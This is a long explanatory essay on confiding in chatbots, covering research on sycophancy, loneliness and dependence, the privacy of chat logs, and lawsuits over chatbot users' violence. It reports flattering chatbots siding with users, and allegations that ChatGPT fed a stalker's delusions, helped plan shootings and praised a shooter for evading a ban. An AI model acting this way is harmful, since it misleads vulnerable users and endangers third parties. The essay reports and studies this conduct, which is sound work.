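The two companies use different tests and rules, so nobody can rank their models from these reports. High scores also don't mean that a model judges well. OpenAI's August tests of its protections for teenagers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 98.7% on self-harm. Common Sense Media issued its "unacceptable risk" rating two months later, partly because referrals to help were unreliable. Avoiding a forbidden reply is easier than giving the right one. If a chatbot wrote a graceful but insulting message for Carol to send to Jean, it would break no rule about self-harm, and the score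 would not show that it had overlooked the sister who stopped answering.

### How well people judge

Defenders of chatbots can fairly argue that a human confidant might have done no better. Carol's friends have also heard only her side. They like her, they may never have liked Jean, and some of them will help her write the message. People can also choose which friend to tell, and someone who wants agreement usually knows who will give it.

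The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this objection in one respect. Flattering replies had the same effect on participants who thought a person had written them, so a flattering friend can do as much harm as a flattering chatbot. The difference is scale, because a popular model that always agrees will mislead everyone who brings it a quarrel, perhaps including Jean.

Professionals also hear only one side, and they miss things. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* retells the story of a woman who was under stress but not suicidal until her mood collapsed during a trip to the cinema with her husband. She attempted suicide that day and survived. If her psychiatrist had asked about self-harm at their last session, she would truthfully have said that she wasn't considering it. It would be unreasonable to expect a chatbot to foresee what she could not. But someone whose crisis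 builds in an afternoon, between weekly appointments, may tell a chatbot before anyone else, so its reply matters a great deal.

Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. When those working with OpenAI graded the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. Platformer points out that there is little agreement on what a chatbot should do when someone mentions self-harm. Giving a hotline number seems better than nothing, but people can easily ignore it.

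The experts' disagreement limits how much any safety score can mean, since a model can't match a standard they don't share, but it doesn't excuse every reply. Clinicians may differ over whether to ask the manager about suicide in the first message or the third, but few would defend a chatbot that sympathized for forty minutes without ever asking.

A friend finds out what happened after she gave advice, an advantage that better training won't easily give a chatbot. If she encourages Carol to send the message and Jean doesn't speak to the family for a year, the friend will know and may be more careful next time. The company behind the chatbot mostly learns whether Carol liked the reply and whether she came back. It could ask her a month later how things stood with her sister, and use the answers in training. That would reward advice for working rather than for pleasing people, though many wouldn't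 reply and some would resent the question.

Few studies directly compare chatbots with the people someone would really turn to. Forum voters are strangers, and most professional standards were written for therapists. A better test would use real quarrels in which both sides had agreed to give their account. A friend, a counsellor and several current chatbots would each hear one side and give advice. Judges who had read both accounts, but didn't know which adviser was which, would then mark what each had noticed, asked and got wrong. The test should include some quarrels in which the person asking was in the right, and some in which the other person needed help more urgently.

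## Whether confiding in chatbots leaves people better or worse off

The warehouse manager felt calmer after forty minutes with his rota assistant and fell asleep. He might have calmed down by two o'clock without it, so the change in his mood doesn't show that the conversation helped. Studies that only measure people before and after they use a chatbot have the same weakness. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, 100 employees worked through a stressful situation in a single session, and their stress about it fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. But they spent the session answering 11 questions about what was bothering them, and answering those questions on paper might have helped just as much.

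Researchers address this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or do something else. The groups should then be alike on average in every other way, so the chatbot is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. The result still depends on the alternative, since using a chatbot may be better than being on a waiting list but worse than talking to a roommate.

### Chatbots compared with people, games and waiting lists

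The most encouraging trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for treatment. *The Digital Mirror* describes this 2025 study by Heinz and colleagues, which enrolled 210 patients with problems such as depression and anxiety. After a month of treatment, symptoms improved more in patients who used Therabot than in those on a waiting list. Clinicians oversaw the conversations and could step in, a safeguard people usually lack when they confide in a general-purpose assistant. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats short-term results like this as fairly strong evidence about structured therapy programs, but not about other kinds of chatbot.

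The main evidence that companion apps help people comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they analysed users' reviews of the apps and then ran experiments, in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with a person did. Other researchers accept that people feel better straight after such a conversation, but doubt that this means much. "Making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard," Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told 404 Media for *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

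In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester university students did one of three activities every day for two weeks. Some texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

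UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot, Sam, improved people's moods compared with journaling and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to show care in return when they were texting a person, and Li suspects that a chatbot falls short because its users never get to give anything back. These findings are a reason for caution about the experiments in which readers rated single messages, since Sam would probably have outscored the human partners in them.

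The comparison put Sam at a disadvantage because students could meet a fellow first-year in person. Some may have become less lonely because they had gained an acquaintance, which Sam could not offer however well it texted. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. Students live among thousands of possible friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks a chatbot companion might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. Nothing in the trial suggests that Sam made anyone lonelier.

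A three-week trial of a real companion app also found no overall effect on social health or relationships. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 adults spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Within the chatbot group, people who badly wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships. That measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so the result suggests who is most affected but not whether they benefit.

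### Four weeks with different chatbots

In some of the largest trials, every participant talked to a chatbot and the researchers varied its design. These trials can show which designs are better or worse, but not whether people would have done better without a chatbot.

In the best-known study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with one of three kinds of conversation. People discussed any topic they chose, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as how history had shaped technology.

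The condition people were assigned to made little difference. After adjusting for time spent, people who used voice were less lonely than those who typed, by a few hundredths of a point on a four-point scale, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People given personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but also a little less dependent. Even these differences are uncertain, because adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment. The type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice.

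The result that drew most attention was that people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use made them lonelier. Someone whose partner left in the second week, for example, would probably be lonelier by the fourth and also have more to tell a chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for anything that happened during the month. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did average time with other people. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

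*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that varied a chatbot's friendliness more precisely. The researchers identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. They made five versions of the model, from cold to very affectionate, by adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts. Then 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics.

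People found the friendlier versions more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Users of the friendlier versions also became more attached over the month. They were about 6 points sadder than other users when conversations ended, and this difference grew. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Moderately friendly versions created the most attachment, and by the researchers' measure the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

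Making the chatbot friendlier had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the politics group would be doing better than one from the emotional group about 52% of the time. People in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once did about as well as those who had spent a month on emotional topics, which suggests that the political conversations had helped and the emotional ones had done nothing. This comparison is weaker, though, because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random.

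Single conversations don't seem to have lasting benefits either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two weeks later, 75% said they had followed its advice, and 60% for severe personal problems, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The participants' well-being had not improved.

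*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to people like Carol, who wanted her chatbot to take her side against her sister. The trial varied how much a chatbot agreed with its user and followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group had none. People with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their mood and the time they spent with other people did not change.

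The most likely explanation is that the flattering chatbot raised participants' standards. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the flattering one the gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers also tested whether flattery turned participants against the friends and relatives they discussed. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral one did. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism rather than flattery.

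The loss of satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen dilemmas in which flattery was likely to do harm, such as whether to refuse someone help. Still, the result is the first good experimental support for the worry that people who get used to a chatbot's patience will be disappointed by their friends. Even defenders of simulated empathy share this worry.

### Taking the chatbot away

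Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked the participants' ChatGPT accounts for lapses.

People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who didn't, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people face to face. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small. With a gap of 0.10, a randomly chosen person who had stopped would be less lonely than one who hadn't about 53% of the time. Stopping had no clear effect on people's emotional state or general well-being, and it didn't change how long they worked.

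Very little of this can be due to giving up a confidant. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that they had started asking relatives for recipes or trying out ideas on colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small requests like these keep people in touch, and that chatbots replace them. If so, the manager may have lost more company by having his assistant do the rota than by confiding in it at night, because he used to have to ask his staff who could work on Saturday.

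The participants knew they had given something up and may have expected to feel more sociable. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), although correcting for this gave similar results. A more serious limitation here is that everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People whose only comfort was a chatbot would probably have refused, so the trial can't show how giving it up would affect them.

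### A year of ordinary use

Trials last weeks, but some people have confided in the same chatbot for years. To study longer periods, researchers mostly have to observe what people choose to do.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They report in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* that people who began using chatbots more for company tended to feel more isolated later, and people who became more isolated tended to use chatbots more later. The first finding is less certain because it rested on a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who became more disconnected still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not predict further disconnection. Folk compared chatbots to "social junk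 food", but he told 404 Media that it would be wrong to call the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and isolation.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Those who used it intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Heavier use at the end of the year was associated with lower well-being, a link mostly explained by less time spent with people in person. The researchers call this displacement, but they measured all three in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. People who became depressed might have stopped seeing their friends and then started talking to a chatbot. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey, and the links were weak.

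A Finnish study looked for changes connected with AI companions in people's social media posts. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) gives the study's conclusion in its title. People who post about their companions are unlikely to be typical users. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, warns that "we don’t yet know what these systems are doing to us."

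### Whether chatbots replace people or lead back to them

The trials give only modest support to Turkle's fear that people will withdraw from each other. Flattering chatbots made people less satisfied with their friends but didn't make them see those friends less. After three weeks, people who used Replika had about the same social lives as people who played word games. The clearest sign that chatbots replace human contact comes from people who gave up AI altogether, but they had mostly been using it for work.

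Defenders of chatbots sometimes hope for the opposite effect, that people will practise on a machine and then talk to a person. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT did suggest some social activity in about 15% of its messages, and it mentioned the value of human connection in 23%. But people can agree with such a suggestion without acting on it, and none of these trials showed that a chatbot had increased the time people spent with one another. A company could design a chatbot for that purpose. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, mentions ElliQ, a companion robot that prompts its users to contact their families.

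The same article raises a problem with judging chatbots by loneliness alone. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it can prompt people to ring someone. If a chatbot removed the feeling completely, a widower might score well on every questionnaire but never join a bowls club. A good trial would therefore record whom people saw as well as how they felt.

### What the makers' records can show

AI companies have far more data on chatbot use than any university. Zhao and colleagues cite *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study in which Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than 1.1 million conversations by subject. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of messages, while relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic have also studied emotional use and found that it was a small fraction of the total.

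These shares count messages, so they can be much lower than the share of people in surveys who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support, which was about one in five users. Someone who sends a chatbot 200 messages in a month, four of them about her marriage, has confided in it, but in only 2% of her messages. The shares also depend on how researchers classify messages. A request for advice on asking a boss for leave might count as practical guidance, even if the employee wants the leave because she can't stop crying.

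A company can estimate how many users rely on its chatbot emotionally by using automated classifiers, programs that detect signs in messages such as seeking support or distress at the chatbot's absence. OpenAI's researchers have used this method. Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT appear in only about 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A classifier can misclassify a joke, and it can't show whether someone who stopped writing has recovered, moved to another app or been admitted to hospital. To learn about well-being, a company has to ask its users or link its records to outside data.

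### Cases of dependence and delusion

A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was telling a companion chatbot about personal difficulties and wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be no one else to talk to. Another talked to a character called Psychologist about a girl he liked and kept going back to it for more guidance.

People can depend on a chatbot and still get real relief from it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that found a group of "satisfied dependents", companion users who were less lonely than others but also had more trouble controlling their use. It also describes Replika users who felt an intense loss when the company altered the product. As far as they could tell, their companion had been doing them good until then.

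Reports of delusion are more alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that chatbots may interact with existing mental health problems, such as by encouraging delusional thinking, and that the media have described isolated cases. If a case is well documented and the transcript survives, a psychiatrist can see whether the patient or the chatbot first suggested, for example, that the neighbours were spies, whether the chatbot ever disagreed, and whether the belief faded once the patient stopped using it. One such case is enough to show that a chatbot can respond dangerously to someone becoming ill.

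Case reports can't show how often people come to harm after confiding in a chatbot, however many there are. Reporters and doctors hear about the people who are harmed, but nobody writes up the user who mentions a fear about the neighbours and gets a sensible answer. Some cases will also be coincidences, because so many people use chatbots. If a chatbot had 100 million users and 2 in 10,000 adults developed a psychotic illness each year whether or not they used it (both figures are invented), 20,000 of its users would fall ill every year, and many of them would have typed their fears into the chatbot first.

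Users' accounts of being saved by a chatbot have the same weakness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 30 of 1,006 surveyed students who used Replika volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They may well be right, and it would be callous to dismiss them, but they can't know what they would have done without it. Students whom Replika had left worse off may also have deleted the app before the survey.

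### How a product can help on average and still do grave harm

Small average effects in trials don't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of confiding in a chatbot changes the well-being of its 100 million users as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Share of users | Number of people | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 million | 2 points better |
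| 69.9% | 69.9 million | No change |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 40 points worse |

The average user gains 0.56 points, because the first group raises the average by 0.6 and the last lowers it by only 0.04. Yet 100,000 people are gravely worse off.

A trial would almost certainly miss the harm to people in the last row. If researchers gave the chatbot to 500 people and something else to another 500, the chatbot group would have a 61% chance of including no such person. If it did include one, her 40-point drop would lower the group's average by 0.08 points, which no statistical test could distinguish from chance. Researchers also tend to screen out people in crisis and monitor the rest, for good ethical reasons, which makes the harm even harder to detect.

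So a company can't answer a report of a suicide by citing a trial in which the average user was fine, although the report doesn't show that most users are in danger either. A positive average also doesn't settle whether the product is acceptable as it stands, because the benefit to the 30 million people who feel slightly better doesn't compensate the 100,000. If the company could prevent most of the grave harm by changing how its chatbot replies to people in crisis, with little loss to everyone else, the average gain doesn't justify leaving the chatbot unchanged.

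Fairly common changes may also not show up in an average. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on health, but 23% of their participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with the beginnings of dependence. About one more person in every 11 showed this pattern among those who had emotional conversations with a friendly version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, and most of the people who showed it may have lost interest when the study ended.

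To find out how often the rare harms occur, researchers would have to start with the people who were harmed. They could take several hundred patients who had just had a first psychotic episode and, with consent, compare their chatbot records from the previous year with those of similar people who hadn't had one. Heavy use among the patients wouldn't prove that chatbots contributed to the episodes, since people who are becoming psychotic may sleep less and type more. But the dated transcripts would show whether the long conversations began before or after the strange beliefs.

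### Who seems most at risk

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that Character.AI users with small social networks who sought emotional support from it had lower well-being. Unhappy people have more reason to seek support, so this doesn't show that the support failed. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their three-week trial but found that flattery affected people with strong social ties about as much as those with weak ones. Dunn thinks companions may help isolated people the most, though these users could also have the fewest people around to notice if something was going wrong.

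How people regard the chatbot may matter as much as their circumstances. In the MIT and OpenAI study, people were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end if they saw it as a friend, trusted it more, had used companion apps before or thought it shared their feelings. People who thought it only recognized their feelings and responded with concern tended to see more of other people. These are correlations, and the researchers tested many, so some are probably due to chance. If an experiment confirmed the findings about shared and recognized feelings, companies would have another reason to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings.

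A bad reply could do the most harm to people with a history of psychosis or severe depression, although the evidence that they are at greater risk comes mainly from individual cases. Researchers know least about the effects on children. The trials described here recruited adults and university students, so they offer little guidance to parents of young teenagers. De Freitas, whose experiments produced the most favourable results for companion apps, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots for the loneliest groups, including young men in their teens and twenties, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

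## What happens to what a user confides

The warehouse manager's forty minutes of typing left a transcript. If he and his wife later fight over custody of their children, her lawyer may want to read it. If he had typed that he was going to hurt his supervisor, the supervisor would have wanted a warning. A therapist has to keep his secrets but also has to act if he becomes dangerous, and these duties can conflict. The company behind his chatbot has to follow privacy law and its own terms, but it has mostly decided for itself what to keep secret and when to act.

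### A therapist's duties

A therapist's duty of confidentiality stops her from telling other people what a patient says. Privilege also keeps it out of court, where a judge could otherwise order her to testify. The US Supreme Court recognized this privilege for federal courts in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996). A police officer had seen a social worker for counselling after shooting a man dead, and the man's family wanted the notes. The court refused because it reasoned that patients won't speak frankly if a lawyer may later read their words aloud, so without the privilege much of the evidence would never exist.

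Justice Antonin Scalia objected that most people would miss their mother's advice more than a therapist's, yet no privilege protects what they tell her. Courts can generally make a friend testify too, because the law protects what people tell a few kinds of professionals, and most people confide in someone else.

The duty to act comes from a California case, Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but let him go when he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

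People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. An exception applies to those who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that a therapist has one with her patient. If she concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded it by the standards of her profession, she must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court wrote that the privilege protecting what a patient confides ends when the public is in danger.

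California has since narrowed the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court held that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood before releasing a teenager who had threatened to kill an unspecified child there. He killed a boy within a day of his release. Under a statute passed in 1985, therapists are liable for failing to warn only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Rules vary by state, and some states allow therapists to warn without requiring it.

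These rules concern danger to other people. If a patient is a danger only to himself, as the manager might have been, the therapist's ordinary duty of care applies, and it may require her to disclose what he confided.

### Who can read the chats

People who confide in a general assistant usually get much less confidentiality than a therapist's patients. Under the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted by late 2025, both companies could train new models on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out. Both also allowed some staff to read conversations, for example to investigate abuse. The companies do not ordinarily train on chats from business accounts, but on some plans the employer can retrieve what staff have typed. If the manager got his assistant through work, his employer may be able to read that he feels hopeless.

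Deleting a conversation doesn't always erase it. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a federal court ordered it to keep them because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. That obligation lasted until September. In January 2026 the court upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Even without a name, a conversation may still identify someone who has described her job, her illness and her sister.

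Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2025 that young people in particular used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that OpenAI could have to produce their most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit. He called this "very screwed up" and argued that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist.

The case for such a privilege is strongest for people who have nobody else to tell. The Supreme Court's 1996 reasoning applies less well to chatbots, because it assumed that patients would stop talking without protection, and users already confide in chatbots without it. Interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest that an empathic reply can be enough to make someone disclose more. A privilege might therefore do more to spare users the surprise of having their conversations used in court than to encourage them to confide.

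A legal privilege for chatbot conversations could also protect the company. Transcripts are often the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone who later came to harm, so a badly drafted rule could stop a bereaved family from obtaining them when suing the company. A better rule would give the privilege to the user, as therapist privilege belongs to the patient, and prevent the company from invoking it in its own defence.

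### Chats as evidence

The leading decision so far went against the user. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York considered about 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Prosecutors accused Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized the documents at his home.

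Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover them. Claude is not a lawyer, and that was enough to decide the point. Heppner also couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let the company train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the last question closer, but concluded that Heppner hadn't consulted Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, since they hadn't told him to use it.

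Rakoff's remark about privileges in general matters most for people who confide in chatbots. Quoting the law professor Ira Robbins, he wrote that all recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined. He added that no such relationship "exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform like Claude. If other courts agree, a user who tells a chatbot about a breakdown can't claim therapist privilege, even if the conversation felt like therapy.

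His argument about the privacy policy is less convincing by itself. Email companies also reserve the right to hand over messages in some circumstances, and a client doesn't lose her privilege by emailing her lawyer. But an email company only carries the message, while Heppner was writing to Anthropic's system and getting answers from it.

A week earlier, in Warner v. Gilbarco, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan had protected the ChatGPT records of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool for preparing the case, like a word processor, rather than as a person to whom the plaintiff had disclosed anything. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* compares the two decisions and sides with Rakoff, on the view that a chatbot is something people talk to. Users have a better claim to keep a chatbot's contents private the more it resembles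 a notebook, even though they confide in it because, unlike a notebook, it answers them.

The decisions don't conflict directly. Warner concerned the work-product rule, which protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. That protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Neither case involved a conversation about grief or a marriage, and neither ruling binds other courts.

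Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* says Heppner's chats are no more privileged than a Google search, but notes a possible exception. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. By analogy, a therapist's privilege might cover a chatbot that she prescribes and supervises, though no judge in these cases decided that.

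Prosecutors don't always need the company's cooperation to get what a user confided. Heppner's documents, for example, were in his house. A spouse who knows the password could also read a user's conversations, and even a perfect privacy policy would not protect the manager from someone who picks up his phone.

### What the company knew

In several lawsuits about violence by chatbot users, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn anyone. How persuasive this argument is depends partly on what the company knew before the violence, which differs greatly between the cases.

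In April 2025 a gunman shot seven people at Florida State University, killing two. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* reports that police obtained the accused gunman's ChatGPT prompts. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about timing, location and weapons (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The widow of one of the dead men sued in May 2026.

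According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. His prompts don't show that anyone at the company read them in time. The widow's claim that the chatbot encouraged the attack is still an allegation.

A company can more plausibly claim that it couldn't have known about a threat than a therapist can, because a therapist hears everything her patient says. But a company can search its conversations automatically for signs of danger. A law that imposed a duty only on companies that actually knew of a threat would give companies a reason not to look. The Tarasoff ruling avoided this problem by also covering threats that a competent therapist should have noticed.

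In the stalking case, the woman at risk says she reported the abuse to OpenAI herself. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), names OpenAI, several affiliates and Altman as defendants. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and produced false clinical reports calling her abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that in August 2025 an automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake. She says she later sent the company a notice of abuse and it did nothing.

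OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. She sued the next day. On 13 April a California judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs and to keep the account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order. The order was meant to protect her during the case, and the judge did not find that her allegations were true.

Her case is closest to Tarasoff because it has an identifiable victim, but she already knew about the danger and didn't need a warning. She wanted OpenAI to cut off his access. That is a much smaller demand on a company than finding a stranger's address and calling the police, and it requires no breach of confidence. The alleged reversal in August shows that having a person make the decision doesn't guarantee a better one.

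### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI knew more before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI has acknowledged several central facts. According to Claims Journal (2026), the company flagged and banned her account in June 2025 over messages that suggested potential violence, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't notice until police released her name. It told Canadian lawmakers that under its updated rules, it would have referred her to the police. Altman apologized to the town in April.

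The victims' lawsuits go much further. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their allegations that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) gives the company's position that reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". No court has yet tested these accounts at trial.

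The conversations became public only after a dispute over secrecy. British Columbia, which is also suing, said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI then asked the court to keep them sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, allowing only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons and explosives.

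The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the judge's reasons. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. This leaves open whether the Act does apply. Even if it does, it allows but does not require a provider to tell American authorities about messages when the provider believes in good faith that someone's life is in immediate danger.

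The complaints quote the conversations at length. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), they allege that the chatbot congratulated the shooter on evading the ban, helped her plan and told her that an attack would make her famous. If the quotations are accurate, they show dangerous sycophancy, a failure separate from the question of whether to call the police. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts can be true, because ChatGPT may have refused those requests and granted others.

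OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It can point out that it never examined the user, has no licence to treat anyone and had no appointment at which to ask her what she meant. Under California's rules, even a therapist might not have had to warn anyone if she had described violence without identifying a target. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI had judged her dangerous enough to ban. The ban made no one else safer, and she returned on a second account.

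A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police in Tarasoff's case were told about Poddar and let him go. But NPR reports that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI could have given them new information about someone they were already worried about.

### A promise to alert parents

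A state can also sue a company over what it told customers, which avoids the question of whether the company has a duty to warn. Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026 for at least $2.035 billion under the state's law against unfair trade practices. The state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), accuses the company of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety.

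According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT for Teens, which can link a child's account to a parent's, didn't alert parents when young users asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that children could easily bypass its protections. OpenAI points to its existing parental controls and says it is working with experts on further safeguards. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint also links weak age checks and parental controls to Tumbler Ridge. The attorney general said no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit.

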